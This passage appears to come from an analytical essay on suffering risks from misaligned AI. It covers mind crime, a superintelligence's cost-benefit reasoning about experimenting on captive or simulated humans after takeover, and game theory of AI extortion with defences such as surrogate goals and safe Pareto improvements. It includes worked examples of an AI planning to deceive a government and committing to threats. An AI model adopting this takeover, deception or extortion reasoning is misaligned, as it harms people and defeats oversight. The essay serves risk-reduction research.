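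This is probably the best argument for negative signals in animals, but it doesn't carry over well to computers. As Tomasik explains, an artificial learner typically receives a number at every step, stored in a fixed number of bits. Storing 1 therefore takes as much memory as storing 0 or −1. The argument could apply to more brain-like hardware, in which stronger signals use more power.

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Carl Shulman asked a related question about how the most pleasure that a given amount of energy could produce compares with the most pain. He imagined computers designed only to maximize pleasure, which he called hedonium, and others designed only to maximize pain, which he called dolorium. By default, he expected them to be equally efficient. Animals may have more things to avoid than to seek, and a deadly injury affects their reproduction more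 than one act of mating does. But Shulman thought neither point was relevant to a machine that evolution hadn't designed.

One commenter replied that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pain might be inherently easier to produce. Shulman answered that evolution had linked pain to bodily damage and that artificial minds need not have that link. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* notes that on some views, including one associated with Epicurus, pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent, so there would be no extreme pleasure to match extreme pain.

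Shulman's question is mainly about agents that want pleasure or pain for its own sake. An AI that only wants its workers to perform well isn't trying to maximize either. His answer still matters for such an AI, because if pleasant and painful signals use the same energy and work equally well, even a very slight preference for happy workers would lead it to choose pleasant ones. An AI with no such preference could end up using either.

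### Whether digital workers could feel anything

None of this would cause suffering if digital workers can't feel. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) lean towards the view that what a system is made of doesn't matter, so silicon could be conscious. They contrast this with the view that only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness depends on neurons or metabolism. They think that current AIs are probably not conscious, but that we have no reliable way to tell.

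Pearce thinks digital computers will never feel anything. He argues that a mind has to bind its experiences into a single whole, that this depends on quantum effects in the brain, and that ordinary computers can't do it. He acknowledges that this is a minority view. If he is right, an AI could fill a galaxy with digital workers and punish them constantly without causing any suffering.

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, gives even present-day reinforcement learners a very small but nonzero moral weight. Most of these programs would fail Metzinger's test because they have no conscious model of themselves, so the two accounts differ widely on how many of an AI's parts could suffer. Sotala and Gloor argue that the simpler the programs that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent AI is to create large numbers of them by accident.

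#### Language models that describe distress

Apparent distress is especially hard to interpret in a language model, a program trained to continue text. If an animal gives up food to avoid a shock, that is some evidence of pain. Suppose we tell a language model that the best move in a game will hurt it, and it chooses a worse move. This shows that it can use the idea of pain in a decision. But it has learned from human writing that people avoid pain, so it could make that choice without feeling any.

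The example also shows why having a distress-like state is different from benefiting from it. The model scored fewer points because it avoided the supposed pain. To apply the removal test here, we would have to suppress the state without changing the model's information about the task. If the model then did just as well, the state wasn't helping, but even a worse score wouldn't show whether the model had felt anything.

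#### Small chances and large numbers

Tomasik proposes handling this kind of uncertainty by multiplying two quantities: how bad it would be if a description such as "in pain" fully applied to a system, and how well the description does apply. If a clear case of frustrated goals counts as −100 and a simple program fits that description one-millionth as well, the program counts as −0.0001. A trillion such programs would then matter as much as a million clear cases.

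The result depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody knows how to estimate. Tomasik says he is very undecided about how much simple subroutines matter. If the right figure is one in a trillion, the trillion programs together matter as much as one clear case, and if Pearce is right, they don't matter at all.

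## Experiments on living people and simulated minds

People can suffer, and an accurate simulation of a person might too, but nobody knows whether a simple worker program can. An AI that had no use for people as workers might still want to learn something from them. Some people find this reassuring because it would give the AI a reason to keep us alive. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they started with a pleasant outcome and then invented reasons for an AI to want it. It is just as easy to start with a dreadful outcome and do the same. We can avoid both mistakes by asking what an AI would want to know about humans and how it could find out using the fewest resources.

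### What an AI could learn from people

An AI planning a takeover would want to predict its opponents' actions and learn how to manipulate them. It would need to know some physiology if it meant to kill people or keep some of them alive, and some psychology if it meant to use them. Later it might want to know how civilizations arise and what any alien minds it meets in space are likely to value.

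A superintelligence could study live subjects, or scan a brain and run the copy on a computer. It could also build a detailed simulation of a person or a society from general knowledge, without copying anyone. Or it could use a coarse statistical model, which predicts what people do without reproducing anyone's thoughts, much as an insurer predicts car accidents.

| Question | Live subject | Scanned brain | Detailed simulation | Statistical model |
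|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physiology | Most reliable | Little use without a body | Good once the AI understands cells and organs | Good for averages, such as a lethal dose |
| Psychology | Good, but each test changes the subject | Best, since the AI can repeat a test on the same mind | Good if the AI's theory of the mind is right | Good for common behaviour, poor for rare situations |
| Predicting opponents | Poor, unless the subject is the opponent | Best, if the brain is the opponent's | Good, with enough records of the opponent | Often enough for crowds |
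| How civilizations arise | Almost no use | Almost no use | Best, since the AI can rerun history | Only as good as its assumptions |
| What aliens value | One example of an evolved species | The same example | Many invented examples | Poor, with one known case |

Live subjects use the most resources for each answer. They need food, space and guards, and they live at normal speed, so an experiment on ageing takes decades. A brain scanner might be hard to invent, and scanning might kill the person, but the AI could then copy the scanned mind, speed it up and reset it. It could also run the same mind twice with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a living person. A detailed simulation needs about as much computing as a scanned brain, and more if it includes the person's surroundings. A statistical model needs almost no computing and is the least likely of the four to involve any suffering.

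An AI would therefore begin with statistical models, especially since people have already left an enormous written record of what they do. It would use more detailed models only when the statistical ones made mistakes that mattered. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, explains that this could be dangerous even if the AI never meant to create a mind, because the best model of a person may itself be a person. An efficient model might avoid this by tracking a range of possible people without simulating any one of them, but it might still reproduce enough of what a brain does to be conscious.

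### Mind crime

Bostrom's *Is the default outcome doom?*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), treats mind crime as a separate way for an AI project to fail because it is easy to overlook, since we normally assume events inside a computer matter morally only through their effects outside it. An AI might create trillions of conscious simulations to improve its understanding of human psychology and sociology, expose them to various stimuli and study their reactions. Once it had nothing more to learn, it might destroy them, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment. Bostrom compares the result to a genocide with far more victims than any in history.

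He did not claim that creating conscious simulations is always wrong, since much depends on what their lives are like. He also mentioned motives other than research. An AI might threaten to mistreat simulated people, or create them to make outside observers unsure whether they were simulations themselves. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, Nathan Rourke's book *Mind Crime* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any potential abuse, exploitation or suffering of digital minds. That definition would include the suffering worker programs of the previous section.

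Destroying the simulations, as Bostrom describes, is grim, but it would also limit how much they could suffer. The AI would delete them to free the computer for other uses, so each might exist only for as long as a test takes. If a trillion simulated people each lived for ten minutes, their experience would total about 19 million years, roughly one four-thousandth of the total if eight billion people spent ten years in misery.

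Most tests wouldn't need to cause suffering. If the AI is testing which argument would persuade a general to surrender, distress in the simulated general is at best a by-product, and it may make the result less accurate if the real general is calm. Suffering would be useful only when the AI is testing how people respond to it, such as how long a city would hold out under siege.

### When an experiment is worth running

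An experiment is worth running if the AI expects to gain more from the better decisions it will make afterwards than it spends on the experiment. If a is the action it chooses, x the result of the experiment, U how well it does by its goal and c the cost, the condition is

E[max over a of E(U | a, x)] − max over a of E(U | a) > c.

The first term is what the AI expects to achieve if it sees the result before it acts, and the second is what it expects to achieve if it acts now. If no possible result would change its action, the two terms are equal and the experiment is worthless, even if the result is interesting.

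Suppose an AI has two plans for deceiving a government, exactly one of which will work, and success is worth 1,000 units. It thinks plan A has a 60 per cent chance of working. If it acts now, it expects 600 units. A perfect experiment would raise this to 1,000, so the AI would give up as many as 400 units to run it. But suppose a statistical model can identify the right plan 99 per cent of the time. With the model alone, the AI expects 990 units, and a perfect simulation of the government's ministers would add only 10.

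Once the AI has taken over, it matters much less what any minister thinks. If fooling the survivors is worth 0.01 units instead of 1,000, the perfect experiment is worth 0.004 units even to an AI with no statistical model at all. The AI should therefore value information about humans most while they can still interfere with its plans, and less once they can't. That value should fall further as the AI's low-compute models improve.

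#### How many subjects the AI would need

Experiments also have diminishing returns. Suppose the AI is estimating an average human trait and loses k times the square of its error. If the trait varies between people with variance σ², the AI's expected loss after testing n people is kσ²/n. One more subject then saves it

kσ²/n − kσ²/(n + 1) = kσ²/(n(n + 1)).

The AI stops adding subjects when the saving from one more is smaller than c, the resources each subject uses. This happens when the number of subjects, n, is about √(kσ²/c). If a mistake becomes a million times worse, the AI will use only a thousand times as many subjects.

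That could still be a very large number. Suppose that relying on a single subject would lose the AI a year's output from the same galaxy as before, which is as bright as 10¹⁰ Suns. If each simulated subject runs for a year on 100 kilowatts, the AI should use about 6 × 10¹⁵ of them, nearly 800,000 times the number of people now alive. Even if they all suffered the whole time, their neuron-years would come to less than a millionth of the total for Earth's history. The AI would need over a million questions of this importance to match that total, and it is hard to think of even one question about human nature that would matter this much to a paperclip maximizer.

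### Simulating evolution

An AI with no further interest in humans might still want to know whether it will meet other civilizations in space. Sotala and Gloor suggest that it could simulate the evolution of life on Earth to help locate the Great Filter. This is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever explains why lifeless matter so rarely develops into a civilization that spreads through space. The difficult step might be the origin of life, the appearance of complex cells, or the evolution of intelligence. If intelligence evolves easily wherever there are animals, for example, the AI should expect more rivals.

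Earth's history is poor evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve, because anyone who asks must live on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was. The AI could avoid this bias by simulating many Earths and counting how many produce intelligent life. If none of a thousand did, it could be 95 per cent confident that the chance per planet was below about 0.3 per cent.

Simulated animals might starve, fall ill and be eaten alive as real ones do, so Sotala and Gloor warn that such simulations could repeat the suffering of wild animals throughout Earth's history. By the estimate used earlier, one full rerun would contain up to 7 × 10³² neuron-years of animal life. At the same 100 kilowatts for every 86 billion neurons, running it would take the Sun's entire output for about two years. An AI with a galaxy of 10¹⁰ Suns could run a thousand such histories with the energy the galaxy produces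 in seven seconds. These figures leave out the oceans, the weather and the animals' bodies, which might need far more computing than their brains. But research of this kind could reach the scale of an s-risk using only a tiny fraction of the AI's resources, which experiments on human psychology probably couldn't.

There are several reasons to doubt that an AI would do it this way. Life existed for billions of years before any animal had a nervous system, so if the difficult step came early, the AI could find it by simulating chemistry and single cells. For later steps, it could represent animals as populations that grow, compete and die out, without simulating what happens in each brain. Natural selection depends on which animals survive and reproduce, so the pain in a detailed simulation would usually be a by-product. The AI could also look at other planets, which would take little extra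 effort if it was already sending probes to them.

The rule for experiments also applies here. If the AI will expand as fast as it can and arm its outposts whether or not it expects aliens, learning how common aliens are won't change what it does. The information is more valuable if armour would take a large share of its resources and be useless in an empty universe.

Studying living humans would help even less with this question. All eight billion people belong to a single civilization, so studying the billionth person would add almost nothing to what the AI knew about aliens. It could learn more from other animals, other AIs, or minds it had designed to differ from ours.

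### When the demand would not shrink

The rule assumes that the AI wants information only to make better decisions. An AI whose final goal was to satisfy its curiosity or discover truths would value the information itself, and a takeover would give it more resources for research without making the answers less valuable. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the same supplement, gives reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would be curious in this way by default. Chess programs win without feeling dedicated, and an AI could likewise test hypotheses without being fascinated by them. If it did value interesting things, it could probably build minds that it found more interesting than ours. People would then be spared endless study, but the new minds would face that risk instead.

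The page allows that an AI might preserve human brains, or keep a digital record of them, and occasionally run copies in a controlled setting. It also describes a scenario in which distant aliens buy the record and run the people in it for their own purposes. This could happen even if the AI lost interest in humans, because it would only have to store the record, which takes few resources.

Another exception is an AI with little else to do with its resources, such as one with a satiable goal. It gives up almost nothing by using one more subject, so c is close to zero and the number of subjects it can justify, √(kσ²/c), becomes very large. In an example from Bostrom, an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips keeps building computers to look for ways it might have failed. Some of those computers might model whoever could be deceiving it, but most of the checking would be about paperclips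 and wouldn't require simulating any minds.

Some questions might also require a conscious subject. An AI that wanted to know which computations cause suffering might have to run some that do. A paperclip maximizer would rarely need to know, since it can observe what a worker does without caring what the worker feels. An AI that slightly disliked suffering would have more reason to find out. To design workers that don't suffer, it might first make a few thousand suffer in tests, as the imagined developer OpenMind did with Emma. If the results spared a trillion workers, the experiments would reduce suffering overall.

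### Laboratory animals and their replacement

Animal research shows how humans behave when they want information from minds they have power over. Researchers and companies use about 190 million animals a year in testing and research, according to Humane World for Animals' *Good news*. That is about one for every 460 land animals killed for food. Farming needs new animals for every meal, while one experiment can answer a question for everyone. We should therefore expect an AI's research to involve far fewer minds than its production, if both involve minds.

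National figures on animals used in research are incomplete. Rise for Animals' *First Look* (2026) counted more than 1.9 million animals, over a million of them fish, in the 2025 reports of 995 American facilities, and warned of major gaps in the reporting. Beyond Animal Research's *More Than 181,000 Animals Lost Their Lives* (2026) cites government statistics showing that New Zealand used 274,985 animals in 2025. Researchers killed 99,711 of these, and breeders killed another 81,332 unused animals. The charity adds that not every animal in the statistics had an invasive procedure or suffered significantly. An AI that could copy a digital subject whenever it needed one would have no surplus of unused subjects, although it might delete the copies just as readily.

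#### The Dachau experiments

In 1942 and 1943, doctors at the Dachau concentration camp forced about 300 prisoners into tanks of ice water to learn how to save German airmen who had come down in cold seas. At least 80 of the prisoners died. The doctors reported that a hot bath revived survivors best, and dozens of later papers cited their data. But in 1990, the surgeon Robert Berger reviewed the records in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and concluded that the study was scientifically worthless. It had no orderly plan, information about the victims was missing, and there were signs that the lead doctor had falsified results.

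A superintelligence would presumably be more careful than the people who ran the German air force's cold-water experiments, but it would still have the problem that starving, terrified prisoners are poor stand-ins for healthy airmen. Results from suffering captives apply mostly to other suffering captives, so for many questions an AI would get better data by treating its subjects well. The German air force wanted to know how people survive in cold water so that it could save its airmen. Most medical research is similarly useful only to someone who wants humans to be healthy, and an AI that doesn't want this has little reason to do it.

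#### What regulators have done

Regulators have recently made it easier to replace laboratory animals. In November 2025 the British government published a strategy for phasing out all animal experiments, starting with toxicity tests that regulators require, according to PETA UK's *The Government Must End Experiments on Animals*. Regulatory tests in the European Union used more than 15 million animals between 2015 and 2023, 40 per cent of them for chemical safety, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to phase out animal testing in chemical assessments*. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted its *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments*, which has 22 actions. The roadmap covers 15 areas of legislation, including pesticides and food additives, and the new methods must maintain existing safety standards, according to EARA's *EU roadmap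 sets path for a gradual phase out of animal testing*.

On 21 September 2026 the FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, replaced the words "animal tests" in its rules with "nonclinical tests". The change makes it clearer that companies can use human cells, computer models or chips that imitate organs to show that a drug is safe enough to try in people. It doesn't ban animal studies or change how much evidence a company needs. On the same day the NIH, which funds medical research, announced $88 million for ten building projects to support such methods. The money comes from a programme that used to pay largely for animal facilities. The NIH also asked laboratories whether they could report each year how many vertebrates they use.

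EUbusiness' *EU unveils roadmap to phasing out animal testing* describes alternatives to animal testing as faster and more cost-efficient, yet chemical safety assessments still rely largely on animals. Some tests that European law requires may produce no useful information, according to a study described in *Animals still being tested for nothing in the EU, new findings show*. By the rule above, nobody should run those tests. Laboratories run them because the law requires it, a reason a superintelligence wouldn't have.

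But a superintelligence would also lack some of our reasons for replacing animal tests. The European roadmap was a response to a citizens' petition against animal testing, and a misaligned AI would not heed a petition. Scientists also use animals partly because they may not use people. An AI that wanted to know about human bodies, and had no scruples about using people, would experiment on them directly until its models were good enough. Sunscreen is usually tested on human volunteers, but the European Commission's *EU moves to more ethical sunscreen testing* (2026) reports that a laboratory method has proved reliable enough to use instead. This is encouraging because it shows that a model can replace human subjects even in research about humans, at least when the question is as narrow as how well a cream blocks sunlight.

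### The risk to people alive now

Some people who worry about s-risks think live experimentation is the most likely way for an AI to harm people alive today. Keeping people alive would take a tiny share of an AI's resources, so even a little useful information might justify it. Experiments also don't require the AI to have an enemy or to care about humans in any way.

This argument makes it plausible that an AI might keep some people for study, but gives little reason to think it would keep most of them. If good data were worth ten billion times as much to the AI as the resources each subject uses, it would want about 100,000 subjects, or one person in 80,000. If there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI experiments on this many people after a takeover, any given person has a one in 400,000 chance of being a subject. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that everyone slowly starves during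 the takeover, that person is 4,000 times as likely to starve as to be a subject. These probabilities are invented, but the gap is large because experiments need only a sample of people, while famine, cold and war can reach everyone.

An experimental subject might suffer for much longer than a person who starves. If starvation takes a month and the experiments last fifty years, each subject suffers 600 times as long, but starvation still accounts for more expected suffering per person. The comparison would reverse only if the AI kept its subjects alive and suffering for more than about 330 years. It could conceivably do so, but only if it had a question that took centuries to answer and that it couldn't answer sooner by using a copy or model.

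The danger would probably be greatest before the AI could scan brains or simulate them well. But an AI still trying to take over has reasons not to abduct anyone, since prisoners need guards and their disappearance might expose it. It could learn how to persuade people by talking to them and seeing what works. The experiments would be most attractive to an AI that had just taken over, still needed some humans and didn't yet understand them, which is a fairly narrow set of circumstances.

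An AI might scan the brains of 100,000 people, choose the most informative one and run a billion copies of it. Nearly all the suffering would then belong to copies of one person. Whether that person would have more reason to fear this than anyone else depends on whether a copy of you is you, which philosophers have not settled.

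## Threats that use suffering to move another agent

An experimenter can often get information without hurting anyone, but a threatener has less choice, because the prospect of harm is what moves the other agent. Suppose one AI tells another that it will create a million suffering minds unless it receives some of the other's energy. If the second AI knew that those minds would feel nothing, it would have no reason to hand over the energy. By the removal test, the suffering is a means, and it works only because the second AI cares whether those minds suffer.

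The waste argument's first premise, that most goals don't refer to sentient beings, does little to rule out threats of suffering. An AI that cares only about paperclips can gain from threatening to cause suffering as long as some other powerful agent cares about suffering. Such a threat would not work on the paperclip AI itself, so anyone who wanted something from it would do better to threaten its paperclips. A threatener would therefore target agents with some compassion, such as an AI that shares human values, or humans while they still have something to give.

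### Threats, trades and warnings

Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* separates threats from trades by comparing each with a default. The default might be what an agent would do if it were simply pursuing its own goals. A trade leaves both sides better off than the default. A threatener offers to return to the default in exchange for a concession, and says it will otherwise do something worse, usually for both sides. An agent giving a warning just tells the other side what the default is.

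Suppose an AI plans to run its mines with workers that suffer, because they are the easiest to build. If it tells a compassionate neighbour about the plan, it is giving a warning. If the neighbour then pays for painless workers, the two have made a trade. But if the AI would otherwise have used painless workers, and switches to suffering ones only so that the neighbour will pay it to switch back, it is making a threat. The neighbour may be unable to tell a trade from a threat, and if it pays every time, it gives other AIs a reason to plan mines whose workers suffer.

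A threat can work only if the target cares about the harm and has something the threatener wants. The two sides must also be able to communicate, and the target must believe that the threatener will do what it says. The target is hardest to convince when the harm lies far in the future, because the threatener can't carry out part of the threat now to prove that it is serious.

### When a threat pays

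Let G be what the threatener gains if the target complies, c what it loses by carrying out the threat, and p the chance that the target yields. A threatener that commits itself expects to gain pG and to lose (1 − p)c, so committing pays when

p > c/(G + c).

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she threatens to press it unless Bob pays her $1,000. The threat makes her money on average if Bob is more than 33 per cent likely to yield. If Bob also had a button that destroyed $2,000 of Alice's money, and was certain to press it if she pressed hers, carrying out the threat would cost her $2,500. Bob would then have to be more than 71 per cent likely to yield for the threat to make her money on average.

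| Threat | c | G | Smallest p at which it pays | Chance of carrying it out at that p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's button | 500 | 1,000 | 33% | 67% |
| Alice's button, if Bob has one too | 2,500 | 1,000 | 71% | 29% |
| Suffering that uses few resources | 1 | 99 | 1% | 99% |

The last row is the most worrying. If causing suffering takes few resources compared with what the threatener could gain, even a threat that will almost certainly fail is worth making. The AI in the earlier example could run 3.8 × 10¹⁹ suffering minds on a trillionth of one galaxy's output. If it demanded a billionth of a galaxy's output for the same length of time, the threat would be worth making if the target had more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of giving in.

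A successful threat usually causes no suffering, because the target gives in and the threatener has no reason to carry out the threat. A threatener may, however, hurt a few minds first to show that it will follow through. Otherwise, all the suffering comes from threats that fail, and threats that need few resources can be worth making even when nearly all of them fail.

Whether the target yields depends on how likely it thinks the threatener is to follow through. Bob would lose $10,000 if Alice pressed her button, so he should pay her $1,000 if he thinks the chance that she will press it if he refuses is above 10 per cent. But if he expects paying to lead to two more demands of the same size, yielding would cost him $3,000 in total, and he should pay only if the chance is above 30 per cent.

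### Why a capable agent might carry out a threat

Once the target has refused, the threatener loses c and gains nothing by carrying out the threat. An agent that always reconsidered at this point would back down, and a target that knew this could ignore the threat. Alice therefore has to bind herself in advance, for example by giving the button to a machine that will press it unless Bob pays. An AI could do the same by building another AI with fixed instructions that the target can inspect. If the target still refuses, the machine carries out the threat even though both sides would now prefer that it didn't.

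The bargaining theory of war explains how rational agents could end up in this position. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the theory to humans and AIs of roughly equal power, but it works for any two agents when neither can easily defeat the other. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.4. But if each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.56, and no split can give them both that much.

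Threats can fail because of a similar disagreement. Suppose Alice has committed herself because she thinks Bob is 50 per cent likely to pay, and so expects to gain $250. Bob thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that she is committed. He expects to lose $500 by refusing and $1,000 by paying, so he refuses, and the machine destroys $10,500 of their money. Greater intelligence would help them both estimate better. But Alice wants to seem committed whether she is or not, and Bob wants to seem stubborn, so each has good reason to distrust what the other reveals.

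Even agents that agree about everything may be unable to trust each other's promises. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, and an AI has a 50 per cent chance of winning one now but only a 20 per cent chance next year, because its rival is growing quickly. Fighting now would get it 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total on average. Next year the rival could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from a war, so it would never leave the first AI more than 0.36. Unless the rival can bind itself to be more generous, the first AI does better to fight now, or to use its threats while they still work.

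#### Commitments made in haste

An agent that can commit to a course of action gains by doing so before its opponent does, because the opponent then has to adapt. *The Commitment Races problem* describes agents that judge actions only by their consequences as both bullies and cowards, since they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and give in to credible threats themselves. If two such agents meet, each would like to commit first.

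The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on preventing conflict between AIs describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. By the time the AIs find out, the demands are fixed and add up to 120 per cent. Each could have promised to lower its demand if the two turned out to be incompatible, but a rival that knew about this promise would have had a reason to demand more. If the commitments include threats to cause suffering, both AIs may end up causing suffering that neither wanted.

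#### Reputation

A threatener might also follow through to make its later threats more believable. Suppose that pressing the button once would make each of Alice's future targets ten percentage points more likely to pay. Each later threat would then be worth 0.1 × (1,000 + 500) = $150 more to her. If she expected to make four more threats, she would gain $600, which is more than the $500 she loses by pressing the button, so she would have reason to press it even without a machine to bind her.

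Carrying out a threat to build a reputation only works if others are watching, and they may react by refusing to deal with the threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests, with considerable uncertainty, that the effect on the threatener's reputation would be bad more often than good. An AI with many potential trading partners would have more to lose from this than one that expects to meet only a single rival.

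### Refusing to yield

The simplest defence is never to yield to threats. If the threatener knows that the target will never yield, it gains nothing by making a threat. Governments try to use this defence when they announce that they won't pay ransoms to terrorists.

But the policy has to be extremely reliable. With c = 1 and G = 99, a target that yields to 2 per cent of threats is worth threatening, and the threatener will carry out 98 of every 100 threats. If the target yields to only 0.5 per cent, threatening it is no longer worthwhile, and the suffering stops. A target that slowly becomes more stubborn therefore increases the suffering until it yields to less than 1 per cent of threats.

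The threatened agent could also yield just rarely enough to make greed unprofitable. Suppose two agents must divide $10, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if refused. If the other thinks $5 is fair, it can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The greedy agent then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more than half. The two still reach a deal most of the time, which is useful if they sincerely disagree about what is fair. For a pure threat, the same reasoning gives a probability just below c/(G + c), where G is what the threatener gains if the target yields and c is what it loses by carrying out the threat. That probability is close to zero when causing suffering takes few resources.

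A refusal policy can't help against a threatener that committed to its threat before learning about the policy, or one that doesn't believe the policy. A threatener might also punish agents for adopting such policies, to discourage others from doing the same. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, worries that this punishment would target what the agent originally cared about, which the policy was meant to protect.

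Language models have responded inconsistently to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports early tests in which some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in as readily to pointless threats as to real ones, even to a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. If an AI gives in to threats that wouldn't hurt it, anyone can make up a threat to use against it. The models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, so newer ones may do better.

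### Surrogate goals

Another defence tries to prevent harm when a threat fails and is carried out. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent really cares about. In Baumann's example, Alice faces death threats from Bob. She changes her goals so that she strongly wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a harmless sphere instead of killing her.

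An AI that cares about suffering could adopt a surrogate goal, such as preventing the creation of spheres, so that threateners would make spheres instead of suffering minds. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published the first post about it in 2017. Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea while thinking about fates worse than death.

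Yudkowsky rejected his version because the modified agent would want to change its goals again. Once Alice really cares about spheres, she has a reason to protect them with another surrogate, or to stop caring about them so that nobody can use them against her. Baumann replies that she could commit herself to keeping her new goals. He also suggests that an agent that chooses a whole policy in advance, and sticks to it, wouldn't need to change its goals. It could decide to treat threats about spheres as seriously as death threats.

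Threatening the surrogate also has to be at least as attractive to the threatener as threatening the original goal. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a threatener may know things the target doesn't. Suppose the target thinks that making suffering minds and making spheres would each use 10 units of resources, but the threatener has found a way to make the minds with 8. It will then threaten to make the minds rather than the spheres. The target could choose a surrogate that uses only 5 units, but this increases the expected gain from a threat. If G is 90, the smallest p at which a threat is worth making falls from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

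Another difficulty is that we usually learn what agents care about by watching what they do. An agent that never uses resources to prevent spheres gives others little reason to believe it minds them, but preventing them takes resources away from its original goals. This problem would be smaller for AIs that could inspect each other's goals directly.

#### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement or it will pay to spread rumours about his business. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The models were supposed to yield to both threats equally often.

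Simply explaining the idea to the models worked poorly. Training them further on examples worked much better, and so did splitting the task into three steps. In the three-step method, the model checked whether the text contained a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. This method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other situations in which money might burn, it changed the models' choices by only about 1 to 5 percentage points.

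These results show that AI agents can learn to respond to a harmless threat as if it were a harmful one. But the experiments didn't include a threatener that could choose what to threaten, so they don't show that surrogate goals would redirect threats. The models could only yield or refuse, whereas a real target might also call for help, fight back or make a counteroffer.

### Safe Pareto improvements

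Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every one of them at least as well off as before, however they would have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* introduces the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim the desert. If both commissions send troops, they start a devastating war.

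The countries can improve the result without knowing what their commissions will decide. They tell the commissions to send a political leader instead of an army, and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions' choice has the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands. If only one claims the desert, its country still gets it, but if both do, the two leaders argue and nobody dies. Each country gives these instructions only if the other does too, since otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

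More formally, let Γ be the original game and Γ′ the new one. Γ′ is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every player i,

uᵢ(outcome of Γ′) ≥ uᵢ(outcome of Γ) with certainty,

where uᵢ measures how good an outcome is for player i by its original goals. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. They don't have to assume anything about what the commissions consider a fair share of the desert.

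Two AIs could use the same approach to take suffering out of their threats. They would bargain as before, but instead of carrying out a failed threat, they would accept a harmless substitute that they had agreed to treat as equally bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AIs could accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. This would prevent suffering only if the simulation contained no minds that can suffer.

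#### Whether agents would agree to them

An agent might refuse a safe Pareto improvement because it expects its rival to demand more once failed negotiations no longer hurt anyone, just as people with insurance may take more risks. Agents might also disagree about which improvement to use and so face a new bargaining problem.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) found conditions under which agents would agree anyway. In one of their examples, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one assistant's employer and 1 to the other's, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to both. If each assistant insists on its employer's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. But the assistants can add a rule to their programs to keep insisting as before, and to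 take the third slot if the negotiation fails and the other program has the same rule. Both employers then get 1 instead of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, agents would always be willing to renegotiate at least far enough that, in general, each gets at least as much as it would in its least favourite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no agent could do better without another doing worse. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, this leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. A compassionate AI facing a threat of astronomical suffering would be far better off with this guarantee, because it could lose no more than what the threatener had asked for.

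The proof assumes that agents can read each other's programs and don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Other papers deal with related problems. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching what happens, including promises not to use certain actions. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton) deals with private information, which safe Pareto improvements alone do not remove. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers someone who must choose which game a group of agents will play but can't predict how they will play it.

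The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that earlier decisions could prevent this. For instance, developers might forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all the humans, the AI could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. An AI that had already locked in a demand might also be unable to renegotiate it.

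### Whether highly rational agents would threaten at all

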